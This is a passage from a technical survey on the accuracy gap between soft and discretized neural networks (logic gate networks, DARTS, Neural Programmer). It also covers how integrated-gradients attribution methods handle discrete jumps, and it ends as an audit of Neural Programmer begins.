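According to Gerlach, Youngsung Kim (2026) further divides the discretization gap into a selection gap and a computation gap. The selection gap is the change caused by replacing each mixture with its top gate while still using the formulas for fractions. The computation gap is the additional change caused by evaluating those gates as true Boolean functions. On binary inputs the computation gap is zero, because the formulas agree with the gates' truth tables at every layer. Image experiments that first convert pixels to bits, such as those by Yousefi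 and colleagues, therefore measure only the selection gap.

### Why near-certain gates are no guarantee

A natural safeguard is to check that each neuron has nearly all its weight on one gate before hardening. Gerlach proves that this check can fail completely, even when the soft network is the best possible one. The proof is short enough to follow by hand. Take $N$ neurons that each choose between the constants 0 and 1, and let the network output

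$$z_0 + \frac{z^* - z_0}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $z^*$ is the best prediction, $z_0$ is a worse one and $g_i$ is the output of neuron $i$. Every neuron puts weight $m/N$ on the constant 1. The soft outputs then add up to $m$, and the network predicts $z^*$. Hardening sets every neuron to 0 as long as $m/N$ is below one half, so the prediction falls to $z_0$. A perfect discrete network exists all the same, namely any in which exactly $m$ neurons output 1.

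With $m = 10$ and $N = 1{,}000$, each neuron's selection is 99% certain. If the best prediction is 0.64 and $z_0$ is 0, hardening still adds 0.41 to the squared loss. Adding neurons makes each selection more certain but does not reduce this increase in loss.

The drop in performance is this large only because a thousand small errors all have the same sign. If half were positive and half negative, they would mostly cancel. The construction still resembles real designs, since class scores in logic gate networks are also sums over many neurons. Scoring both versions would reveal the failure at once, because the whole drop appears as a discretization gap. The theorem therefore shows that gate certainty is no substitute for testing the hardened network.

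### Measured gaps on image datasets

Yousefi and colleagues trained plain logic gate networks, with six layers of 64,000 neurons, on eight datasets and averaged the results of five runs on each. The datasets in the MNIST family contain small black-and-white images of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs from 10 and 100 classes.

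| Dataset | Soft, test | Hardened, test | Test gap (points) | Training gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.33% | 98.16% | 0.17 | 0.0 |
| QMNIST | 98.33% | 98.17% | 0.16 | 0.0 |
| KMNIST | 97.14% | 97.0% | 0.14 | 0.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.37% | 90.0% | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| EMNIST letters | 91.43% | 91.04% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| EMNIST balanced | 84.57% | 84.28% | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.04% | 50.72% | 1.31 | 0.0 |
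| CIFAR-100 | 23.86% | 23.1% | 0.76 | 3.05 |

Hardening lowers accuracy by well under half a percentage point on the MNIST family and by about one point on the photographs. On CIFAR-10, the soft and discrete versions both reached 100% on the training images, so comparing them only on those images would have missed the gap.

For their main experiments, again on CIFAR-10, Yousefi and colleagues used networks of up to 12 layers with 256,000 neurons each. The gap between the soft and discrete versions of the plain networks grew with the number of layers. They reported that hardening reduced accuracy by about 3%. In the trained 12-layer network, 49.81% of neurons had gate weights about as spread out as before training, most of them in the early layers.

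Their remedy brings hard selection into training by combining Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through estimator. This reduced the gap by 98% and left no neuron in its untrained state. It also reached the plain network's best hardened accuracy 4.5 times faster. But the experiments stopped at 48 hours of computing time, when the plain network was still improving, so more training would probably have reduced its gap.

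The team explains the benefit through the curvature of the loss. If $g$ is the noise, $\tau$ the temperature and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scaled scores $z/\tau$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\mathrm{softmax}((z+g)/\tau))\big] = L(\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)) + \frac{\pi^2}{12\tau^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H) + O(\tau^{-3})$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature in all directions, so training with noise favours flat regions, where moving the weights onto a single gate changes the loss little. But the approximation is reliable only at high temperatures. At $\tau = 0.1$, which the team gives as an example of strong smoothing, the neglected terms can be larger than the curvature term. The experimental evidence is stronger. Noise without the hard forward pass already shrank the gap, and adding the hard pass shrank it further but slowed learning slightly.

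Their temperature tests also show that a small gap does not guarantee high accuracy. The gap stayed low at every temperature they tried, but final accuracy was 57.5% at $\tau = 1$ and 48.0% at $\tau = 2$. Judged by the gap alone, the two networks would have looked about equally good.

*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) varies the straight-through estimator by using a low temperature in the forward pass and a high one in the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, this produced the most even use of the 16 gate types among the methods compared. Even use suggests that the gradient reaches more of the gate types, but it does not measure how much accuracy the network loses when its soft choices are made discrete.

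### Hardening the network during training

Another approach is to harden part of the network early so the rest can adapt to it. Wang, Mao and colleagues noticed that the convolutional layers, which scan small patches of the image, settle on their gates sooner than the later layers. Their procedure tracks the average entropy of the gate weights in each layer. Entropy is zero when one gate has all the weight and highest when all 16 share it equally. Once the first layer's entropy stops changing, the procedure hardens that layer, trains the rest on its binary outputs, and repeats this with the next layer. The final, non-convolutional layers stay soft until the end.

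They compared this adaptive schedule with two fixed ones and with hardening only after training. All the figures are accuracies of hardened networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | After training only | One layer every 20,000 steps | One layer every 10,000 steps | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 60.74% | 61.52% | 62.20% | 62.92% |
| Small | 65.27% | 66.24% | 66.57% | 66.87% |

Hardening early improves results by about two points, and most of that gain does not require the adaptive schedule. Each neuron in these networks also learns which inputs to read. The team reports that often more than 90% of neurons end training with one dominant gate and input pair, yet hardening late was evidently still not the best choice.

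In a six-layer network, hardening more layers during training steadily reduced the gap between the soft network and its discrete version. Hardening all six layers gave the smallest gap but not the most accurate discrete network. The team suspects that hardening every layer left too little of the network free to learn within the training budget. In the temperature tests, too, the setting with the smallest gap did not produce the best discrete network.

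Wang, Mao and colleagues also report higher accuracy than with Gumbel noise, for which they tried several settings. They argue that the noise does not resemble the errors that hardening introduces. Their method also trained faster, because a hardened layer takes less computation. With four layers hardened, training ran 1.8 times as fast as in the fully soft network.

### Predicting which gates are harmful to fix

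Entropy is a convenient signal for when to harden, but it is computed from a neuron's gate weights alone and does not reflect how much the rest of the network depends on that neuron. Gerlach tested whether entropy predicts the harm from hardening. The test replaces one neuron's mixture with a single gate, keeps the rest of the network soft, and records the change in loss on validation images. Gerlach applied it to two types of network trained on CIFAR-10, with five runs of each. The two types are Compact-S, which follows the design of Wang, Mao and colleagues, and TreeLogicNet-S, which builds each convolutional unit from a small tree of seven gates.

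The rival predictor is a first-order score, which estimates the change in loss from the slope:

$$S_i(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}\,\big(a_{i,k} - a_i\big)\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's soft output, $a_{i,k}$ is its output with gate $k$ alone, and $\partial \ell / \partial a_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $a_i$. Training already computes this slope, so the score takes little extra computation. If the score is negative, fixing the gate should lower the loss.

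Gerlach used the score to judge the gate that already had the largest weight, and also to choose a new gate, the one with the lowest score. The table gives rank correlations between each predictor and the measured change in loss, as ranges over four convolutional layers. A correlation of 1 means the predictor ranks the neurons perfectly.

| Predictor | Gate that the test fixes | Compact-S | TreeLogicNet-S |
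|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the gate weights | largest weight | 0.05 to 0.37 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
| First-order score | largest weight | 0.74 to 0.99 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| First-order score | lowest score | −0.63 to −0.24 | −0.36 to 0.45 |

Entropy is a weak guide, as the theorem suggests. The score works well for judging the top-weighted gate but badly for choosing a replacement, because it relies on a slope, which describes the loss only near the current point. Switching to the top-weighted gate typically moved the neuron's output by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas switching to the gate with the lowest score moved it by about 0.65. Choosing the lowest score therefore tends to select the gates for which the estimate is least reliable.

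Gerlach then restricted the replacements to gates that change the output only slightly. These seemed to perform better than the top-weighted gates, but the advantage disappeared when Gerlach chose gates using one half of the validation images and tested them on the other half. Choosing the gate with the largest weight therefore remains the best practical rule for these networks, though it has no guarantee.

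The score was then used to decide when to harden each neuron, by fixing its top-weighted gate once the neuron's score had stayed negative for several checks. The table gives the accuracy of the hardened networks. Compact-M is a larger version of Compact-S.

| When the gates become hard | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 64.63% | 67.67% | 59.29% |
| All at once, partway through training | 66.41% | 69.26% | 60.50% |
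| One by one, when the score stays negative | 66.25% | 69.34% | 60.76% |
| One by one, when the entropy settles | 64.11% | 68.47% | 59.97% |

Using the better predictor gives no clear advantage over fixing every gate at the same time. Gerlach concludes that exposure to discrete computation during training matters more than careful scheduling. The single-gate test may also contribute to this result, because it measures each gate while all the others stay soft, but hardening changes many gates together and their effects can interact.

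The study also partially replicates the layer-by-layer method. When Gerlach stopped the network from learning new connections once hardening started, as Wang, Mao and colleagues do, the method reached 65.99% on Compact-S, 1.4 points higher than hardening after training. When the network kept trying new connections, the method reached only 64.10% and there was no gain.

### Operator weight and operator effect in architecture search

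Researchers in neural architecture search met this problem earlier and in a more severe form. They use gradient descent to design a network as well as train it. In DARTS, the best-known method, each connection in a large supernet runs several candidate operators and averages their outputs with softmax weights. The candidates include convolutions, pooling and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. After the search, DARTS keeps the operator with the largest weight on each connection and retrains the resulting network.

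In *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested whether operators with large weights are the useful ones. For each operator on three randomly chosen connections of a trained supernet, they removed the connection's other operators, retrained the remaining network until it converged and measured its accuracy. The ranking by weight often disagreed with the ranking by accuracy. In a simpler search space where the only operators were a skip connection and a convolution, the skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of 14 connections, but keeping the convolution gave higher accuracy on half of them.

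Their explanation is that a good weight in an average is not the same thing as a good operator on its own. Suppose that all the connections within a block are estimating the same ideal output $m^*$. A connection receives $x$, which is already an estimate of $m^*$, and its convolution produces another estimate, $o(x)$. If the errors of the two estimates are uncorrelated, the average has the smallest error variance when the skip connection's weight is

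$$\theta_{skip} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(o(x) - m^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(o(x) - m^*) + \mathrm{Var}(x - m^*)}$$

With error variances of 3 for the convolution and 1 for the input, the skip connection gets a weight of 0.75. As the supernet improves, $x$ moves closer to $m^*$ and this weight rises. The weight is right for averaging the two operations, but a network made mostly of skip connections can compute very little.

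To support the assumption of a shared target, the team swapped connections at random in a trained supernet. Its accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 81.1%. The same treatment reduced the accuracy of VGG, whose layers each compute something new, from 92.7% to 9.8%.

Their alternative, perturbation-based selection, removes one operator at a time from a connection, measures the drop in validation accuracy, and keeps the operator whose removal lowers accuracy the most. It then tunes the supernet for a few epochs (passes through the data) before moving to the next connection. The table shows the CIFAR-10 test error of the networks each rule selected. NAS-Bench-201 is a benchmark that stores the results of already trained architectures.

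| Search space | Largest weight | Perturbation | Perturbation, all weights held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DARTS | 3.00% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| Skip connection or convolution | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| Random noise or convolution | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 45.7% | 11.89% | 6.20% |

In the third row, one of the two operators outputs pure noise, yet it still had the larger weight on some connections. The last column comes from supernets that never learned operator weights. In three of the four spaces, they led to better networks than supernets that learned these weights. Some of the improvement comes from the tuning between steps. In the standard space, tuning with the largest-weight rule gave an error of 2.85%, so the new selection rule accounts for the remaining 0.24 points.

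Testing an operator by removing it takes less computation than testing it by keeping only that operator, but the two tests can give different results. If two convolutions do nearly the same job, removing either one does little harm, even if the connection needs at least one of them.

Later work accepted the finding but qualified both the remedy and the diagnosis. Zhang, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Connection Sensitivity Matters for Training-free DARTS*, discuss methods that save computation by applying the perturbation idea to untrained supernets. These methods replace validation accuracy with a score summed over all the network's parameters, so operators with more parameters tend to be selected regardless of merit. This criticism applies to the replacement score, not to the original test based on accuracy.

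Zhang and Ding (2021), in *Delve into the Performance Degradation of Differentiable Architecture Search*, repaired DARTS in a different way, by swapping two learning rates so that the operator weights changed quickly and the supernet's other weights slowly. On NAS-Bench-201, this raised the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of the selected networks from 54.30% to 92.97%. Whether the largest weight is a useful guide to which operator to keep can therefore depend on the training procedure. This fits the logic gate results, where switching to the top-weighted gate usually changed a neuron's output very little.

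### Which version to score

A test score applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Logic gate researchers report the accuracy of the hardened (discrete) network because that is what the chip runs, and Neural Programmer's 34.2% is also a hardened score. Other researchers test and use the soft version. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) present a system that learns its own vocabulary of program steps and refines each program by gradient descent at test time. The system could convert the refined program to discrete steps before running it, but the team runs the soft program to avoid a mismatch with the search. The scores are therefore for soft programs, and a discrete program made from the top-weighted steps would be untested.

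The discretization gap is the difference in accuracy between the soft network and its discrete version on the same test data. Two versions with the same accuracy can still give different outputs. If, out of 1,000 images, the soft network alone is right on 50 and the discrete version alone is right on another 50, the gap is zero, but the two disagree on at least 100 images. Researchers can count these disagreements without additional runs, and the count matters whenever someone explains or formally verifies one version and deploys the other.

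Neither figure measures how close the hardened network is to the best discrete one. On Compact-S, fixing all the gates partway through training produced discrete networks that were on average 1.8 points more accurate than those hardened at the end. The networks hardened at the end therefore have a discrete optimality gap of at least about 1.8 points of accuracy. The gap could be much larger, because nobody knows the accuracy of the best assignment of gates.

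### How far the image results carry over

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and from networks much less accurate than ordinary image classifiers. Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset, where their best network reached 23.54% accuracy. Results this low cannot show how large the gap would be in a logic gate network that solved a hard task well.

Voting also makes these networks less sensitive to wrong gates. Compact-S has 80,000 neurons in its last layer, or 8,000 votes per class, so a few wrong gates near the output rarely change the predicted class. A Neural Programmer answer depends on four operators in sequence, and replacing `argmax` with `first` at one step can change it completely. The typical gap of one to three points between soft and discrete versions on images is therefore not a reliable estimate for networks that select short programs. Those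 networks also use fractional masks, which can change what an operator computes, and an image experiment with one mixture per neuron does not test this effect.

The architecture search results have a different limit because DARTS retrains the selected network before testing it. Its test errors therefore measure the quality of the choice, not the accuracy lost immediately on hardening. Its operators also have weights, which adapt to the mixture during the search. Neural Programmer's operators are fixed, like logic gates, but its selector makes a new selection for every question, so a top-weighted operator could be reliable on one kind of question and misleading on another. An average over a test set would hide that difference.

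## Explaining a discrete choice with gradients

Attributions address individual cases, such as why a network chose `argmax` for one question and `first` for another, which test-set accuracy does not explain. But many attribution methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so the flat stretches and jumps that obstruct training also cause problems for them.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

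The simplest gradient method multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. It fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the method attributes nothing to $x$, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

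Integrated gradients, the method introduced in that paper, instead collects slopes all the way from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together along a straight line. In the example, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

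The result depends on the reference input, but the attributions always add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_i IG_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the sum of the integrands is the rate at which $F$ changes along the path. In practice, a computer averages the gradient over a finite number of points. The paper found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and it advises users to check the sum and add points if it is inaccurate.

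### A step gets no credit

Suppose $F(x)$ is 0 up to $x = 0.5$ and 1 above it. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1, but the slope is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it is undefined. Since a single point contributes nothing to an integral, integrated gradients gives $x$ an attribution of 0, and sampling more points along the path does not help.

This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that $F$ is continuous. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, require absolute continuity along the path, a stronger condition that also excludes some unusual continuous curves that climb even though their slope is zero almost everywhere. Kinks are not a problem, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains for ReLU, the function $\max(0, x)$ used in many networks. The $\max(0,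 \cdot)$ inside Neural Programmer's soft operators is therefore fine, but hard selection is not. If the phrase matches and numbers taken from the question stay fixed, the question can affect the hardened network's answer only through the choice of operators and columns. A tiny change in the word vectors almost never changes these choices, so every word gets an attribution of zero, even if an empty question would have led to a different answer.

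When the attributions total zero, the user can at least see that something is wrong. A function that mixes smooth and discrete parts can produce a result that is more plausible but still incomplete. One example is $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot [x_2 > 0.5]$, where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output stays at 0 for the first half, jumps to 0.5, and then rises smoothly to 1. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, so the attributions leave out the jump of 0.5.

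### A steep curve in place of the step

An obvious remedy is to explain a smooth substitute. Softmax over two options with scores $x - 0.5$ and 0, at temperature 0.01, gives the first option a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-100(x - 0.5)}}$$

This is a logistic curve of steepness 100. It rises from practically 0 at $x = 0$ to practically 1 at $x = 1$, so the true attribution is 1. However, nearly all the rise takes place within 0.05 of the centre, and the result of a numerical sum depends on where its points happen to fall:

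| Steepness | Points | Left-hand grid | Midpoint grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1.32 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 40 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12.50 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

With 20 points, the left-hand grid (0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on) has a point at 0.5, where the slope is 25. The nearest midpoints are at 0.475 and 0.525, where the slope is 7. To keep the error at about 1%, the number of points has to grow in proportion to the steepness, so the integral takes more computation at a lower temperature.

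Checking the sum catches these errors when there is only one input, but with several inputs the errors can cancel. Suppose the output is half of a logistic curve in $x_1$ centred at 0.5 plus half of one in $x_2$ centred at 0.525, both with steepness 100, and both inputs move from 0 to 1. The correct attribution for each input is 0.5.

| Method, with steps of 0.05 | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Sum |
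|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Left-hand sum | 0.66 | 0.35 | 1.01 |
| Measured output changes, divided by gradient | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The left-hand sum's total is only 1% off, but it gives $x_1$ almost twice as much credit as $x_2$. The last row uses the framework from *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which measures how much the output changes between neighbouring points and divides each change among the inputs with weights that sum to one. Here the weights are proportional to the gradients at the end of each interval. The total is exact by construction, but the division is no better than before. On a true step all the gradients would be zero, so these weights would be undefined.

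### Exact integrals for piecewise-linear networks

For some networks the integral can be computed exactly. A network built from ReLU and similar layers is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) uses this in an algorithm called ExactLine. The algorithm follows the path layer by layer and finds every point where some unit switches on or off. The gradient is constant between neighboring points, so the integral needs only one gradient per piece. In the paper's small example, a network scores loan applicants by age and income, and the path runs from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000. The breakpoints are at ages of about 23.3 and 26.7, which divide the path into three pieces.

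With the exact values available, the pair could measure how wrong the usual sums are. They chose a number of sample points for which the attributions added up to approximately the right total, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends, and tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Average error of the sampled attributions | Gradients for the exact result | Points for 5% error, left-hand sum | Points for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
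|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

So in real networks too, a correct total is little evidence that the individual attributions are correct. The last three columns leave out images that needed more than 1,000 sample points. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at both ends of each interval, needed fewer points on average than the simpler sums but did worse on some images. It would not help with the logistic curve of steepness 100. That curve's slope is practically zero at both ends of the path, so the trapezoidal sum with 20 intervals is again 1.32.

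ExactLine removes sampling error, but it covers only continuous networks, so it does not account for jumps. It also cannot handle a soft selector like Neural Programmer's, because it does not cover curved functions such as softmax.

### Which output to explain

Before repairing the method, a user has to decide which number to explain. Suppose that five rows are selected, and the selector divides its weight between count and an operator that leaves the scalar answer at 0. A change of wording then shifts the weight on count:

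| Weight on count | Change in probability | Change in soft answer | Change in discrete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.60 | +0.50 | +2.5 | +5 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | +0.10 | +0.5 | +5 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | +0.30 | +1.5 | 0 |

Attributing the probability of the chosen operator tells us which words made the selector favour count. Attributing the soft answer tells us which words moved the weighted average, including the contributions of operators that the hardened network never runs. To find out why the system in use answered 5 rather than 0, we have to attribute the discrete answer. In the last row, the first two explanations divide up a sizeable change although the system's answer stays the same. (An answer such as "Cuba" must first become a number, for example 1 if the system answers "Cuba" and 0 if it does not.)

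Each choice can be explained separately by attributing the probability of the chosen operator, much as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* attributes the probability of every output token of a translation system in turn. Softmax is smooth, but in a program of several steps, the probability is guaranteed to be smooth only if the earlier selections are soft. If the hardened network passes only the chosen operator's vector to its history network, a change of operator at step two makes the probabilities at step three jump.

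Transforming a model's score can change the explanation even if all cases stay in the same order. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on a public dataset about forest cover. They attributed the network's raw score to the input variables, then did the same for the score's approximate rank among all scores. They scaled each list so that the most important variable had a credit of 1. When they switched from score to rank, the credit for elevation rose from 0.755 to 0.947, and vertical distance to water moved from ninth place to fifth. Lenders must choose between explaining the score and explaining the rank when they approve a fixed share of applicants, because an applicant's rank then decides the outcome.

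### Measuring the jumps directly

Merrill and colleagues worked at ZestFinance, a company that worked on loan underwriting in the United States, where lenders must explain each decision based on a model. Some of their models combined neural networks with decision trees. A tree's output changes only at thresholds, so integrated gradients cannot explain it. The team extended the method and filed patent applications on decomposing these mixed models.

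Generalized Integrated Gradients separates the model's continuous and piecewise-constant behaviour along the straight path. It first lists the trees' thresholds and finds where the path crosses them. Between crossings, it applies ordinary integrated gradients. At each crossing, it measures the jump and credits it to the input whose threshold the path crosses. In the example $x_1 \cdot [x_2 > 0.5]$, the smooth part gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and the jump gives 0.5 to $x_2$, so the total is now correct.

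If the path crosses several thresholds at the same point, the method splits the jump among the inputs according to their Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could switch from their old values to their new ones.

The team claims that this is "the only correct method" under a small set of axioms. The proof covers functions that are continuous except at thresholds on single inputs. Four of the axioms are familiar: completeness, linearity, symmetry, and no credit for inputs that the function ignores. Others require that an unchanged input gets no credit, that reversing the path reverses the sign of the credit, and that credit depends only on how the function behaves close to the path.

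This locality axiom is open to dispute. It excludes ordinary Shapley values, which depend on combinations of old and new values far from the straight line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares the two approaches on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path, while a Shapley method splits the credit equally. The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which is hard to reconcile with the ZestFinance team's view that their credits are objective.

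The problem is clearer with a binary input. Suppose $x_2$ is a yes-or-no flag and the model computes $x_1 \cdot [x_2 > c]$. Every threshold $c$ between 0 and 1 gives the same outputs on all possible inputs. But the path crosses the threshold at $\alpha = c$, where the output jumps by $c$, so the method attributes $c$ to the flag and $1 - c$ to $x_1$. The flag gets most of the credit if the threshold is 0.9 and very little if it is 0.1. The axioms determine a unique attribution for each formula, but that attribution depends on $c$, which doesn't affect the output for any real input.

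The experiments were also easy to pass. In one, the team added a third input to a two-variable classification task. This input was pure noise, a mixture of noise and the correct answer, or the correct answer itself. It received no credit in the first case, some in the second and all in the third, as it should with any reasonable method.

Hardened logic gate networks fit the theorem if they convert images to bits by comparing each pixel with fixed thresholds. However, equally bright pixels cross their thresholds together on the path from a black image to the input. When $k$ thresholds coincide, the algorithm evaluates the model $2^k$ times, so thirty equally bright pixels would need about a billion evaluations. Merrill and colleagues report that simultaneous crossings were rare in their own data, at no more than a few in a thousand.

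A selector like Neural Programmer's does not fit, because the boundary between two operators depends on many coordinates of the question vector at once. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover slanted or curved boundaries, although they suggest assigning credit along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. We can derive a rule of this kind from softmax. Let $g$ be the score of one operator minus the score of another, and suppose the path crosses $g = 0$ once, at the point $x^*$, where $g$ changes at a nonzero rate and the output jumps by $J$. As the temperature falls to zero, the integrated gradients of the soft choice assign to input $i$ the following share of the jump:

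$$J \cdot \frac{(x_i - x'_i)\, \partial g / \partial x_i}{\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\, \partial g / \partial x_j} \quad \text{evaluated at } x^*$$

The shares add up to $J$, and when the boundary depends on a single input, the rule agrees with Generalized Integrated Gradients. A computer can find $x^*$ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the crossing, without summing over a steep curve. But the division of credit for the jump then depends entirely on the slopes at one point, where the two operators tie and the input is a mixture of the real question and the reference. Merrill and colleagues also warn that other smooth approximations of the same step can divide the credit differently.

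### Switching discrete inputs one at a time

Inputs can also be discrete, which causes a related problem because a straight path then passes through values that cannot occur. El-Mahmoud and colleagues study systems that classify records of network traffic as normal or hostile. A record has continuous fields, such as duration, and discrete ones, such as the communication protocol. Halfway along the path, a record might be half one protocol and half another.

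PA-IG starts from a real training record close to the decision boundary. It first moves only the continuous fields to their new values and applies integrated gradients along this part of the path. It then switches the discrete groups one by one in a fixed order and credits each group with the change in output its switch causes. The credits add up to the full change in output if the output is absolutely continuous on the first part of the path and the integral is exact.

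Applied to $x_1 \cdot [x_2 > 0.5]$, with $x_2$ as a binary flag, the methods disagree:

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalized Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PA-IG (continuous input first) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same idea, discrete input first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

PA-IG's result no longer depends on the threshold, because the flag takes only the values 0 and 1. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove a more general result. If two models return the same information on all valid inputs, an explanation method that queries only valid inputs explains them identically. But PA-IG does not guarantee that its own queries are all valid, because the continuous values can change before the protocol switches, and the new values can be incompatible with the old protocol.

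The order of switching also matters. Suppose an alarm goes off only if a record uses a certain protocol and carries a certain flag, and the reference has neither. The first switch changes nothing, so whichever group switches second gets all the credit. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that changing the order can move credit between interacting groups without changing the total.

Averaging over all orders, as Shapley values do, would remove this dependence. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with bank forecasts, recommends a hybrid of this kind, with Shapley values for the discrete changes. Short programs would need little computation. With four operator choices and four column choices, there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to combine the old and new selections. However, this method would credit the selections rather than the words of the question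 that caused them.

The results for PA-IG are mixed. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing highly ranked fields with average values and correlating the effect on the output with the attributions. Averaged over four datasets, PA-IG scored 0.43 and standard integrated gradients scored 0.57. However, the standard version used a vector of zeros as its reference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of switching discrete groups. The test can also create impossible records, which PA-IG is meant to avoid. When the team altered records to mislead the classifier and then repaired any violations of the protocol rules, PA-IG's attributions stayed more stable than those of most other methods.

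PA-IG would not handle a hard selector inside the network. If the selector switches operators while the continuous fields are changing, the output jumps on the smooth part of the path, and the credits no longer sum to the total change in the output.

### Paths through real words

Words are discrete inputs too, but a network receives each one as a vector, so a straight path passes through vectors that belong to no word. The network was not trained on such vectors, and its gradients there may reveal little about how it processes real text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path to keep it closer to the vectors of real words. At each step, the method looks for a suitable word near the current one and adjusts that word's vector so that every coordinate moves steadily from the input towards the reference, which the sum requires.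 The resulting points are close to the vectors of real words but usually don't match them exactly.

Sanyal and Ren compared the method with four other gradient methods on three language models and three sets of film reviews. They judged each explanation by how the model's prediction changed when they removed the top-ranked words or kept only those. They report better results in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but in five of the nine, one of the older methods was best on at least one measure. The method has two variants, and a single variant was best on all three measures in only two combinations. For RoBERTa on the IMDB reviews, standard integrated gradients did better on every measure, even though the new method's bent path stayed closer to real words.

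This approach is also limited because the sum approximates an integral only if neighbouring points are close together, and the words in a finite vocabulary are some distance apart. A path with small enough steps therefore has to include points that are not words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) spaces its points evenly along the straight line before looking for the nearest words, which keeps the steps more regular. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) changes one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so each point on the path has at most one unreal word. None of these paths removes a jump caused by a hard choice inside the network.

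Integrating gradients along a path may not suit large language models at all. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a gradient-based attribution with a version that integrates the gradients from a reference of zeros. In the settings tested, integration made the attributions worse and required considerably more computation. According to the paper, the attributions were worse because the inputs along the path are unfamiliar to the model.

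## An audit of Neural Programmer and the choice of baseline

Mudrakarta and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Neural Programmer in 2018 to find which parts of a question drove its choices. They trained their own copy of the network, which answered 33.5% of the development questions correctly, and then kept its weights fixed. They edited questions and tables to check whether the network depended on the words with high attributions. They also audited one network that answers questions about images and another that answers questions about passages of text.

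### What the audit attributed

The team explained the program's eight selections (four operators and four columns) one at a time and did not attribute the final answer. For each selection, integrated gradients divided the change in the chosen option's probability among the inputs. The inputs are the words of the question and the results of a preprocessing step that looks for matches between the question and the table. This step appends marker tokens to the question and also produces two vectors, tm and cm, which favour certain columns. (The names presumably stand for "table match" and "column match".)

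The reference input keeps the same table but uses an empty question made of padding vectors and sets tm and cm to zero. The credits therefore measure what the question contributed given this particular table, and the table receives none.

The team set a selection's attributions to zero if the network made the same selection for the empty question, or if the selection had no effect on the answer. For example, the column chosen alongside `first` has no effect because `first` ignores columns.

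### The "most gold medals" figure

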